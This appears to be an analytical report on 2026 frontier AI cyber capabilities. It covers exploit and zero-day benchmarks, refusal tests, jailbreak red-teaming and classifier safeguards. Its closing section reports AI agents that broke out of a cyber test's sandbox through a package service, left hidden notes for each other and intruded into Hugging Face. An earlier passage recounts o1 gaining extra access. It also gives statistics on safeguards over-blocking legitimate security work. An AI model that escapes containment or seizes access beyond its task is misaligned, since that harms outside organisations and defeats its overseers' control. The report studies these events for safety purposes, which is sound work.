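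In May 2026 AISI was still developing tests with defences, and in July its ranges still had no active defenders, defensive software or penalties for triggering alerts. In OpenAI's range, the scenario closest to a defended network requires the agent to discover the network's detection rules and avoid triggering them. If the agent sets off too many defences at once, the range temporarily locks it out. GPT-5.5 passed this scenario, while GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Instant failed.

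That is some evidence that a strong model can work around automatic defences, but the test is lenient. The lockout is temporary, the agent can look up the rules, and one success in 16 trials is enough to pass. In a real network, the other 15 attempts might have alerted the security team. Stealth also may not be improving along with other skills, since Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on Irregular's separate evasion tasks, at 52% and 51%.

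OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that severe harm requires a series of successful steps, so safeguards along the way can stop an attacker who has already completed one. An attacker who depends on the model throughout must get past all of these safeguards, which lowers the chance of success. The safeguards help less against a skilled attacker who needs the model for only one difficult step.

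## Searches for unknown flaws in real software

For a skilled attacker, the one difficult step is often finding a zero-day in the target's software and building an exploit for it. Evaluators can test this directly by giving a model real, current software and a goal such as taking control of the machine. They don't plant a flaw, and they have no known solution to compare against. If the model succeeds using an unpublished flaw, it can't have learned that flaw from its training data. Failure is harder to interpret, because the software may contain no flaw that leads to the goal.

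### Anthropic's search with Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that Anthropic ran in the weeks before it announced the model. The researchers put each program and its source code in a container without internet access and ran Mythos Preview there through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They prompted it, in essence, to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Many copies then worked in parallel, each on a different file so that they did not all find the same flaw. Each copy read the code, looked for places where it might fail, and ran the program to test them. It then produced either a bug report with a demonstration or a statement that it had found nothing. A final copy read the reports and discarded flaws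 that were real but trivial.

The team mostly looked for memory errors, which are common in code written in the languages used for browsers and operating systems. Automatic tools can confirm these errors almost without mistakes, but no tool can do this for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. Mythos Preview also reported many logic flaws, but the team could not confirm them with the same certainty.

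One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It allowed a remote attacker to crash the machine. Another had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video library that testers had run on large numbers of random files. A 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system was more serious. Mythos Preview found it and, with no human help after the first prompts, built an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of certain servers.

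The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure means little because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The model also failed at some of the hardest tasks. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layers of defence stopped it from exploiting any of them. It did build exploits that give full control to an attacker who already has an ordinary account, often by combining two to four flaws. It also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates one cloud customer from another, but could not turn it into a working exploit. It found browser flaws and built the first stages of the attacks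 on its own. Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make some of these attacks more severe, including one that let a web page take over the operating system's kernel.

### How many of the findings were real

Anthropic had found far more flaws than it could check, so it hired security contractors to review the most serious ones. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the first 198 reports, and Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if this rate held, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws.

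Results from a larger sample were less favourable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the first weeks of a programme giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software, along with Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical.

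Anthropic reports flaws to maintainers privately and usually waits up to 90 days before it publishes details, or about 45 days after a patch. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so outsiders had little to examine. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, or fingerprints, of the unpublished reports. When it later releases a report, anyone can check it against its hash. A match proves that Anthropic had written the report by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was important.

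In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected to having to take the results on trust and rejected the common view that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has since published more. The table compares the first figures from its public dashboard with those Anthropic (2026) gave in November. Coopersmith (2026) relayed the first figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The count of candidates for May comes from the Glasswing update.

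| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from 6% to 12%. The November totals include findings from other Claude models. They also exclude many duplicates that Anthropic had counted before (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), so the table probably understates the growth in reports.

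Anthropic gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2% for November, but Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that this rate covers only the candidates that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. The rate also counts flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without outside review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

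Whether this amounts to a success is disputed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen traced the difference to VulnCheck counting entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, which leaves out many of the patches on the dashboard. VulnCheck's criticism about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's newer open-source scanner. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had nine still to assess.

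VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as evidence against the model being dangerous. But the number could be low either because the flaws were useless to attackers or because defenders patched them before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the programme. It also does not measure what an attacker with the same model could do, because Anthropic found these flaws in order to report them.

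Glasswing's partners report much larger numbers from their own software. Anthropic says about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148.

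Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, CyberScoop reported. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October the company had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, and another 5,500 from open-source scanning. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. Only some partners answered the survey behind these figures, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can check only the open-source part, since companies can patch their own products without announcing what they found.

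### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

None of these counts shows how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from a far larger search. Epoch AI examined this question in June 2026, treating exploitation and discovery separately.

For exploitation, it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index to compare models that had not all taken the same tests. It then fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025 and calculated how far ahead of the line each new model was. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

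Epoch AI had to adjust some of the scores first. For example, ExploitGym's creators told it they estimated that 60–70% of the benchmark's flaws allow code execution in the default set-up, so it treated exploiting 65% of them as a perfect score. Any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from only four tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench. The seven-month figure is therefore less certain than an average of fifteen tests might suggest. But the four tests cover different kinds of attack and come from several organisations, so a quirk of one benchmark is unlikely to explain the lead.

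According to the review, some people had thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 partly because they relied on tests of an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger.

Epoch AI could not find a suitable benchmark for flaw discovery that models had not already nearly mastered, so it counted publicly catalogued high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect greater spending on searches as well as the effect of a new model, because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models and OpenAI had a similar programme. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search.

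Two further pieces of evidence made Epoch AI doubt that discovery had improved much. First, AISLE, a security startup, reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among thousands of files, so this is weak evidence of how well those models would do in a full search. Second, in an earlier test on curl, which several AI scanners had reportedly already checked, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI inferred that earlier models had already found what Mythos Preview could find. But if few flaws remained in such a heavily checked program, the test could not have shown much difference between a good searcher and an excellent one.

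VulnCheck gives a more direct example of earlier tools competing with Anthropic's. AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. Maintainers had apparently patched several other flaws before receiving Anthropic's reports.

An early version of Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test partly controls for the size of the search. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source software, though the computing used in each run may have differed. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two least severe of five categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. This suggests that Mythos Preview was at least twice as good at finding faults, a far smaller improvement than on Firefox 147, where the number of working exploits rose from 2 to 181.

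This evidence supports Epoch AI's conclusion reasonably well. The gain in exploitation was large, and there was also a gain in discovery, though its practical size is uncertain. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in discovery were that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws matter. It probably raises fewer false alarms because of its skill at exploitation, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. The large sample of severity ratings, and curl's rejections later in the year, give some reason to doubt how far the model's judgement can replace a person's.

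### FrontierCyber

Zero-days found in open-ended searches are a poor basis for comparing models, because the results depend on the software chosen, the tools, the timing and luck. A flaw also stops being a fair test once its finder discloses it. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* is an attempt to measure the same skill in a repeatable way.

Each challenge has an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is a real system, such as a phone, a database or a file-processing service, with its usual defences turned on where the set-up supports them. The objective is a security outcome, such as reading another app's messages. The configuration sets the model's starting access, tools, information and budget. In one challenge, the model can attack a phone only by sending it a text message. Irregular does not tell the model which flaw to look for or which route to take, and it confirms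 success with a hidden flag.

Because nobody knows the solution, Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be, and rates it Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. It bases the rating on how exposed the code is, how closely experts have already examined it, how strong its defences are and how many flaws an attack would probably need to combine. Irregular also looks for partial progress. On a phone, for example, a browser should not be able to learn which other apps the owner has installed. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name turns up in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the phone's protections.

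Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular gives these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The comparison between the two models is sound because Irregular tested both on the same version of the benchmark. Irregular's predicted difficulty levels are less reliable, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite result is also based on only seven challenges. A model with a 30% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about 8% of the time.

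Some of the 86 solutions exploit known flaws rather than zero-days, because some challenges test whether the model can exploit old versions of software. Astra also found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in a widely deployed open-source database system, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another, on an up-to-date phone, let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. According to OpenAI, Irregular estimated that, at equal prices per token, each success across its three sets of tests cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol.

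### OpenAI's own tests of Astra

In Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's test on software like that in its internal systems, the model gets the source code and attacks an isolated copy. OpenAI reports these successes:

| Type of target | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runtimes, which execute other programs' code | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Parsers, which read files in a particular format | 0 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
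| Egress proxies, which control outgoing network traffic | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| All | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

These programs are only the first layer of OpenAI's protection. Runtimes, for example, sit inside containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines, so Astra could succeed against them without being able to break out of OpenAI's real systems. Its successes still mean that a company should not rely on this layer alone to contain a model. OpenAI will not name the software until it has finished reporting the flaws.

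For its expert-led trials, OpenAI chose harder targets, including a browser and an operating-system kernel that were both hardened and widely used. It wanted to know what Astra could do without the help people normally give a model in such work, such as suggesting ideas, pointing to promising parts of the code or stopping it from following a dead end. The experts could supervise the trials for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas or influence the direction of the research.

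Astra received a goal, the target's source code and working copies, and common tools such as debuggers. It ran in Codex at a reasoning effort called Ultra and could use the web and up to 64 subagents, additional copies of an AI agent that work on parts of the task.

In the browser trial, Astra found several unknown flaws and combined them into a complete attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release. That took another 12 hours. The finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox. According to OpenAI, opening a single HTML file in the browser was enough to run Astra's commands on the computer.

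In the operating-system trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in the latest source code and build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full administrator control. This kind of attack, called privilege escalation, requires some existing access to the machine. The browser attack could in principle provide that access, but OpenAI does not report combining the two. Astra then wrote vulnerability reports and patches, and OpenAI told the affected maintainers.

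These trials are better evidence about independent action than Anthropic's browser attacks in April, because experts were not allowed to contribute ideas, while Anthropic's researchers helped extend some of the exploits. The experts told Astra to move to the official release, but that corrected a mistake in the test and gave no hint about how to succeed. The main weakness is that OpenAI describes two successes without stating how many targets it tried or how often Astra failed. It also doesn't report the cost or any result for Sol on the same targets.

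### Whether Astra can break hardened targets

OpenAI rated Astra Critical partly because of these two attacks on hardened software. Irregular, whose results appear in the same system card, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Differences between the tests could explain the different results.

| | OpenAI's expert-led trials | Irregular's FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | A browser and an operating-system kernel, perhaps others | 226 challenges on many kinds of software and devices |
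| Information | Source code and web access | Varies by challenge; no public internet |
| Budget | Up to 64 subagents; 41 hours for the browser | Fixed for each challenge; amounts not published |
| Published browser result | Escape from the sandbox and control of the host computer | Code execution with the content sandbox switched off |

The browser results are consistent with each other. In OpenAI's trial, Astra found an exploit to escape the content sandbox. Irregular disabled the content sandbox for the challenge it describes, so the challenge did not test whether Astra could escape it. Irregular notes that a real attack would need a further exploit to do so.

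The budgets may matter more. If all 64 subagents had worked throughout the browser trial, they would have put in about 2,600 agent-hours. Few evaluators could spend that much agent time on each of 226 challenges, and results on long cyber tasks depend heavily on the budget. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests could mean that it lacked the skill, or that it ran out of time or tokens.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular defines "hardened", and Anthropic uses the term broadly. Carlini and colleagues write that all the exploits they discuss worked against "the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". That includes the FreeBSD exploit, even though the usual protections against that kind of flaw did not apply in the affected code. An attack can therefore succeed on a system with every defence enabled without defeating the strongest of them. Irregular may use "fully hardened" only for targets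 where the usual protections do apply, but it doesn't say so.

Astra broke into the official release of a hardened browser, so it can defeat at least some hardened software without human ideas, even though it failed on other targets. How often it can do this is uncertain. The first of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, and two detailed successes are weak evidence of that. The second condition, on new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, sets no such number and would be enough by itself. But OpenAI's summary of its verdict refers to many well-protected systems and so follows the first. Irregular's much broader sample is better evidence of the range of software Astra can exploit. In that sample, Astra's zero-days affected important software but not the best-protected targets.

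OpenAI's verdict is reasonable as a precaution, but its statement about many systems goes somewhat beyond the published evidence. Two successes would be much stronger evidence that many other hardened products are vulnerable to Astra if they came from two trials rather than ten. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the number of trials, or by letting Irregular repeat its hardest challenges with source code and 64 subagents.

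## Requests for malicious code and the safeguards against them

OpenAI and Anthropic ran most of the tests described so far on models with few or no cyber restrictions. Most people who might misuse a model have only the public version, and many do not need a zero-day. A criminal who already has a stolen password may only want a program that encrypts files. The danger then depends on whether the model can write working malware and whether it will do so when asked. Refusal tests measure only willingness, so they do not show whether ransomware from a model that always complies would run, or how effective it would be from a model that refuses nine times out of ten.

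### Why the cards report little on malware

The cyber chapters for Astra and Mythos 5.1 report many scores for building exploits but none for writing malware. One likely reason is how the companies define dangerous ability. OpenAI's Critical level covers zero-day exploits and new kinds of complete attack, so skill at writing ordinary ransomware would not bring a model closer to it. Anthropic's Tier 1 covers meaningful help with known attack techniques, and Anthropic's models are already in that tier.

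A second likely reason is that much malware is ordinary programming. Ransomware, for example, encrypts files just as backup software does, and differs mainly in who holds the key and whether the owner agreed. A model that writes good commercial software already has most of the skills required, so a basic malware test would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

Malware is also harder to score than an exploit. An exploit works if it retrieves a secret, and a program can check that in seconds. The value of malware to a criminal depends largely on how long it survives on a machine monitored by security software and people, and few evaluators have built such an environment.

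The first two reasons justify putting little effort into tests of basic malware, but not neglecting evasion, which is difficult and matters a great deal to a real attacker.

### Tests that run the code

The most direct evidence on working malware in Anthropic's cards comes from a test of its safeguards. An AI attacker, a helpful-only Claude model, can call a second model up to 400 times to try to direct it through a harmful task in an isolated environment. The tasks include ransomware, self-replicating programs, data theft and attacks on known flaws. In one example, the goal is to encrypt a victim's folder, lock the key so that only the attacker can use it, and contact the attacker's server. An automated check confirms whether the goal was achieved, so code that only looks like malware does not count as a success.

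In June 2026 the attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards on, but only 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic presents these figures as evidence that the new safeguards work, but the older models' results also reflect their ability. Anthropic designed the tasks so that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete them. By its own account, models weaker than its current best can usually carry out attacks of this kind, including ones that require ransomware or a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine).

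However, Anthropic's 73% figure covers malware and other tasks together, and some of the tasks are simple or have legitimate uses. The attacker is also a capable programmer and may have contributed to the result. Encrypting a folder in a test environment does not show that the same program would get past antivirus software.

Astra barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion in Irregular's short challenges (52% against 51%), although it never failed in the other two domains. Evasion may improve more slowly than exploit-building because it offers less feedback. A failed exploit usually produces an error that the model can study, but a model caught intruding may not learn which action led to its detection.

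The evasion scores could also have stayed near 50% because there were so few challenges. Irregular's set has only 22 across three domains, so few of them can be about evasion. If both models reliably solve the same half and fail the rest, their averages will stay near 50% until a model masters one of the hard challenges. The result gives reason to doubt that evasion has kept pace with Astra's other skills, but it rests on too few challenges to show that progress has stopped.

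AISI has tested models against basic defences on a larger scale. For Mythos 5, it added a range called Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones and has antivirus software on every machine, older protocols switched off, and signed traffic that an intruder cannot alter in transit. Anthropic reports AISI's finding that no model completed Doing Life, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23. Mythos 5 reached that step more consistently than any other model, although Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. AISI's later comparison of open-weight models, in July, used ranges without defensive software.

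Ordinary antivirus software therefore did not stop the models from completing most of the attack, but the range only records detections, so an agent that triggers an alarm can carry on. AISI also does not state in its summary how much malware the models wrote, and antivirus software has less to detect when an intruder relies on the operating system's own tools. The results are better evidence of the models' ability to move through a lightly protected network than of their ability to disguise malicious programs.

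### What the models refuse

Anthropic's main test of whether a model will help with malicious coding runs the model in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with the usual tools and instructions. The test has 61 malicious requests, including ones for malware, for code to flood a website with traffic, and for software that monitors people without their consent. Another 61 requests are sensitive but permitted, such as running a tool that maps a network or checking a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic makes each request ten times, for a total of 1,220 runs, without the classifiers and other protections it adds to released products.

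| Model | Card | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June 2026 | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | June 2026 | 95.4% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 90.3% | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | September 2026 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 90.3% | 98.4% |

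The permitted requests matter because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the malicious ones. Mythos Preview refused the largest share of malicious requests but failed to help with about one permitted request in eleven. Mythos 5 almost always helped with permitted requests but complied with about twice as many malicious ones as Mythos Preview did. One model can still do better than another on both measures, as Mythos 5 did compared with Sonnet 4.6.

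Small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a difference between models. Anthropic updates the test between cards, and Mythos 5 scored 90.7% and 99.0% when Anthropic tested it again in September. Running the same request ten times also provides much less information than running ten different requests. The gap of almost seven points between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 equals about four of the 61 malicious requests.

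The published average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Mythos 5.1 did not refuse in about 59 of 610 malicious runs. Those failures could come from six requests that got through almost every time, in which case a user with a different request would gain little by repeating it. They could instead be spread evenly, with every request getting through about one time in ten, in which case a user who kept trying would usually succeed. The average measures only whether the model complied, not whether any malware it wrote would run.

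Mythos 5.1 refused more malicious requests than Opus 5 on this test. But in a broader automated audit of the models' behaviour, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily, and more readily accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A model may refuse an openly malicious request and still help someone who claims to be a security tester.

OpenAI tests its models with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that AI attackers wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. On the cybersecurity part, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. As in Anthropic's test, the models ran without the classifiers that protect the released product. The scores aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because a plainly worded request is easier to refuse than a jailbreak.

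The gap between Astra and Sol probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI expected its older models to do badly because the attackers had targeted models of that generation. Astra's training also included attacks from some of the same sources. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise those attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose work it had kept out of training.

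OpenAI uses a second test to measure how a model copes with an attacker who keeps changing tactics, which a fixed set of prompts cannot show. The attacker adapts over several messages, and the model succeeds only if it resists every attempt. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those used in its training. Even so, a model that resisted each attack with a probability of 91.5% would resist ten in a row only 41% of the time if the attacks were independent, which is a good reason for a developer not to rely on refusals alone.

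### The layers around the model

Anthropic's next layer monitors conversations independently of the model's own judgement. A probe, which is a small detector, screens all traffic using the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. When the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model trained as a classifier checks it, and the two results together determine whether to block it. The classifier needs more compute than the probe, so it runs only on flagged conversations. Anthropic trained the classifier mostly on long agentic tasks because it considers these the route to widespread abuse.

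The system detects overt hacking reliably but not instantly. In Anthropic's ExploitBench test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. That is early in a 300-turn attempt to build a browser exploit, when a model may still be reading the code. Writing a simple malicious script could take far fewer turns, though such a request might also reveal its purpose sooner. The ExploitBench result is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifiers stop short malware requests.

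When a request to Fable 5 is flagged, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users see a message when this happens, and that Fable 5 can be set to refuse instead. The fallback greatly reduces the ability to produce exploits. On Firefox 147, Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5.

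The fallback to Opus 4.8 achieves less against ordinary malware, because that weaker model can produce much of it. Anthropic's AI attacker completed 57% of its tasks with Opus 4.8. The 5% for Fable 5 appears to cover only what Fable 5 itself produced, since the attacker was told when the safeguards had blocked a request. Consistent with this reading, Anthropic argues that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks beyond what Opus 4.8 already offered. That claim is about added risk, and the risk that Opus 4.8 already posed remains.

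Other safeguards apply to the user's account. A user's history can clarify an ambiguous request, so OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from people it has flagged as potentially high-risk. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days for its Fable and Mythos models, partly to manage malicious activity better. These measures work only if the company can link related requests.

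The last layer is trusted access. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to a small number of partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing. By November, organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity could apply for Mythos through an expanded Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI updated its similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for Astra. Vetting lets a developer consider who is making a request as well as its wording, but it gives attackers a reason to steal approved accounts. It also does not protect against attacks that a model starts without a malicious user, which the next section covers.

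### How well the safeguards held

Outside testers have found these protections hard to break, but not unbreakable. The findings on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's cards:

- AISI got Fable 5 to answer single offensive questions within hours and, after about two more days, to carry out some steps of longer attacks, but not to complete such attacks reliably.
- Participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts against very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks but no universal one, which would unlock most or all cyber tasks.
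- The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and did not obtain a complete working exploit from that model alone.
- Another company, 10a Labs, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
- The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that drew useful information from Fable 5.1 on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

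AISI's result deserves particular weight because its testers made progress quickly and were still working when Anthropic released the model. The bounty is weaker evidence than its size suggests because participants could not use the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks. Anthropic does not expect its classifiers to be perfect. For Fable 5, it expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

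*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that the two models had returned after a jailbreak prompted US export controls. A new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This result shows that Anthropic repaired the gap, but gives little information about unreported techniques.

Anthropic nevertheless wrote in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. Both accounts can be true, because a jailbreak can worry a government without scoring highly on all four of the criteria Anthropic uses to rate jailbreaks: how much ability it adds, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it.

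### Defenders who send the same requests

Attackers and defenders often need the same code. A company's security tester may ask for a working exploit to prove that a server needs a patch, and an intruder may ask for the same exploit in the same words. No classifier can distinguish the two requests from the text alone, because they differ in who is asking and whether the server's owner has given permission.

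Anthropic decides which activities to block based on who usually benefits from them. It blocks prohibited uses and, for the general public, high-risk dual-use work. It tries not to block defensive tasks such as writing secure code, fixing known flaws and responding to incidents. Fable 5.1's block on searching compiled programs for flaws follows the same reasoning, but it also blocks researchers who examine commercial products without the source code.

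Even where the requests do differ, blocking can stop far more legitimate requests than malicious ones because attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 security requests come from attackers, and that a classifier blocks 99% of those and 2% of the legitimate ones. It would block 99 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, so about 95% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. A developer can block fewer legitimate requests by making the classifier less sensitive, but more malicious ones will then get through.

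The 98.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code test was measured with the classifiers off, so it does not reflect this drawback. Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 shows some of it, since they are the same model with different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points to a footnote in which Anthropic attributes a 5.1-point loss on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, to Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. According to paddo, the tasks had no cyber content. The safeguards also affect people who encounter an attack but are not attempting one. In a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back to Opus 4.8.

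Anthropic has been reducing how often its safeguards block legitimate security work. It found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer real conversations that an AI grader had judged purely defensive than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5. Anthropic deliberately chose the wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Opus 5. Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before, but the 55% figure alone doesn't show whether the classifiers have become more accurate or cover less.

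Trusted access partly solves the problem by letting vetted defenders do work that the public model blocks. It suits a bank's security team better than a lone volunteer maintaining an open-source library, who may struggle to prove a professional need. Anthropic also offers Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest patches for a person to review. This gives enterprise customers much of the defensive benefit without direct access to the model, but only for the tasks the product supports.

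The value of blocking malicious requests depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. In AISI's July tests, the downloadable model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on hacking puzzles as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic expected to complete its ransomware and worm tasks. The two models may not match as closely on malware tasks, but if GLM-5.2 is comparable there too, someone who wants ordinary ransomware can run a model on their own computers, where no developer's classifiers can stop them. Blocking such requests on a commercial model would then hinder defenders more than determined attackers. The case for strict blocking is stronger for advanced exploits, where the best closed models are still well ahead.

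## Models that attacked systems outside their test

Refusals, classifiers and vetting guard against people who ask for an attack. In July 2026, models attacked outside companies and volunteers without being told to, because they were trying to complete cyber tests. These incidents are evidence of how a capable model uses its skills when its task is too hard, which benchmark scores don't measure.

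OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 describes an earlier, milder case, in which the model attempted a hacking puzzle whose target computer had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control interface that OpenAI had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the flag. OpenAI considered this harmless troubleshooting but also saw elements of power-seeking, because the model had gathered extra access once its goal proved impossible.

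### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The 2026 intrusion began in ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark, which OpenAI ran on several models without the classifiers that normally block such work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes the attack to two of these models. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to Sol and trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents.

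OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could download software packages from an internal service that was connected to the internet. The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in this service, including some its developer did not know about. They also used the service to leave notes for each other.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
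|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes in the package service during training, then reached the internet through it | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its cyber tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | |
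| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data |
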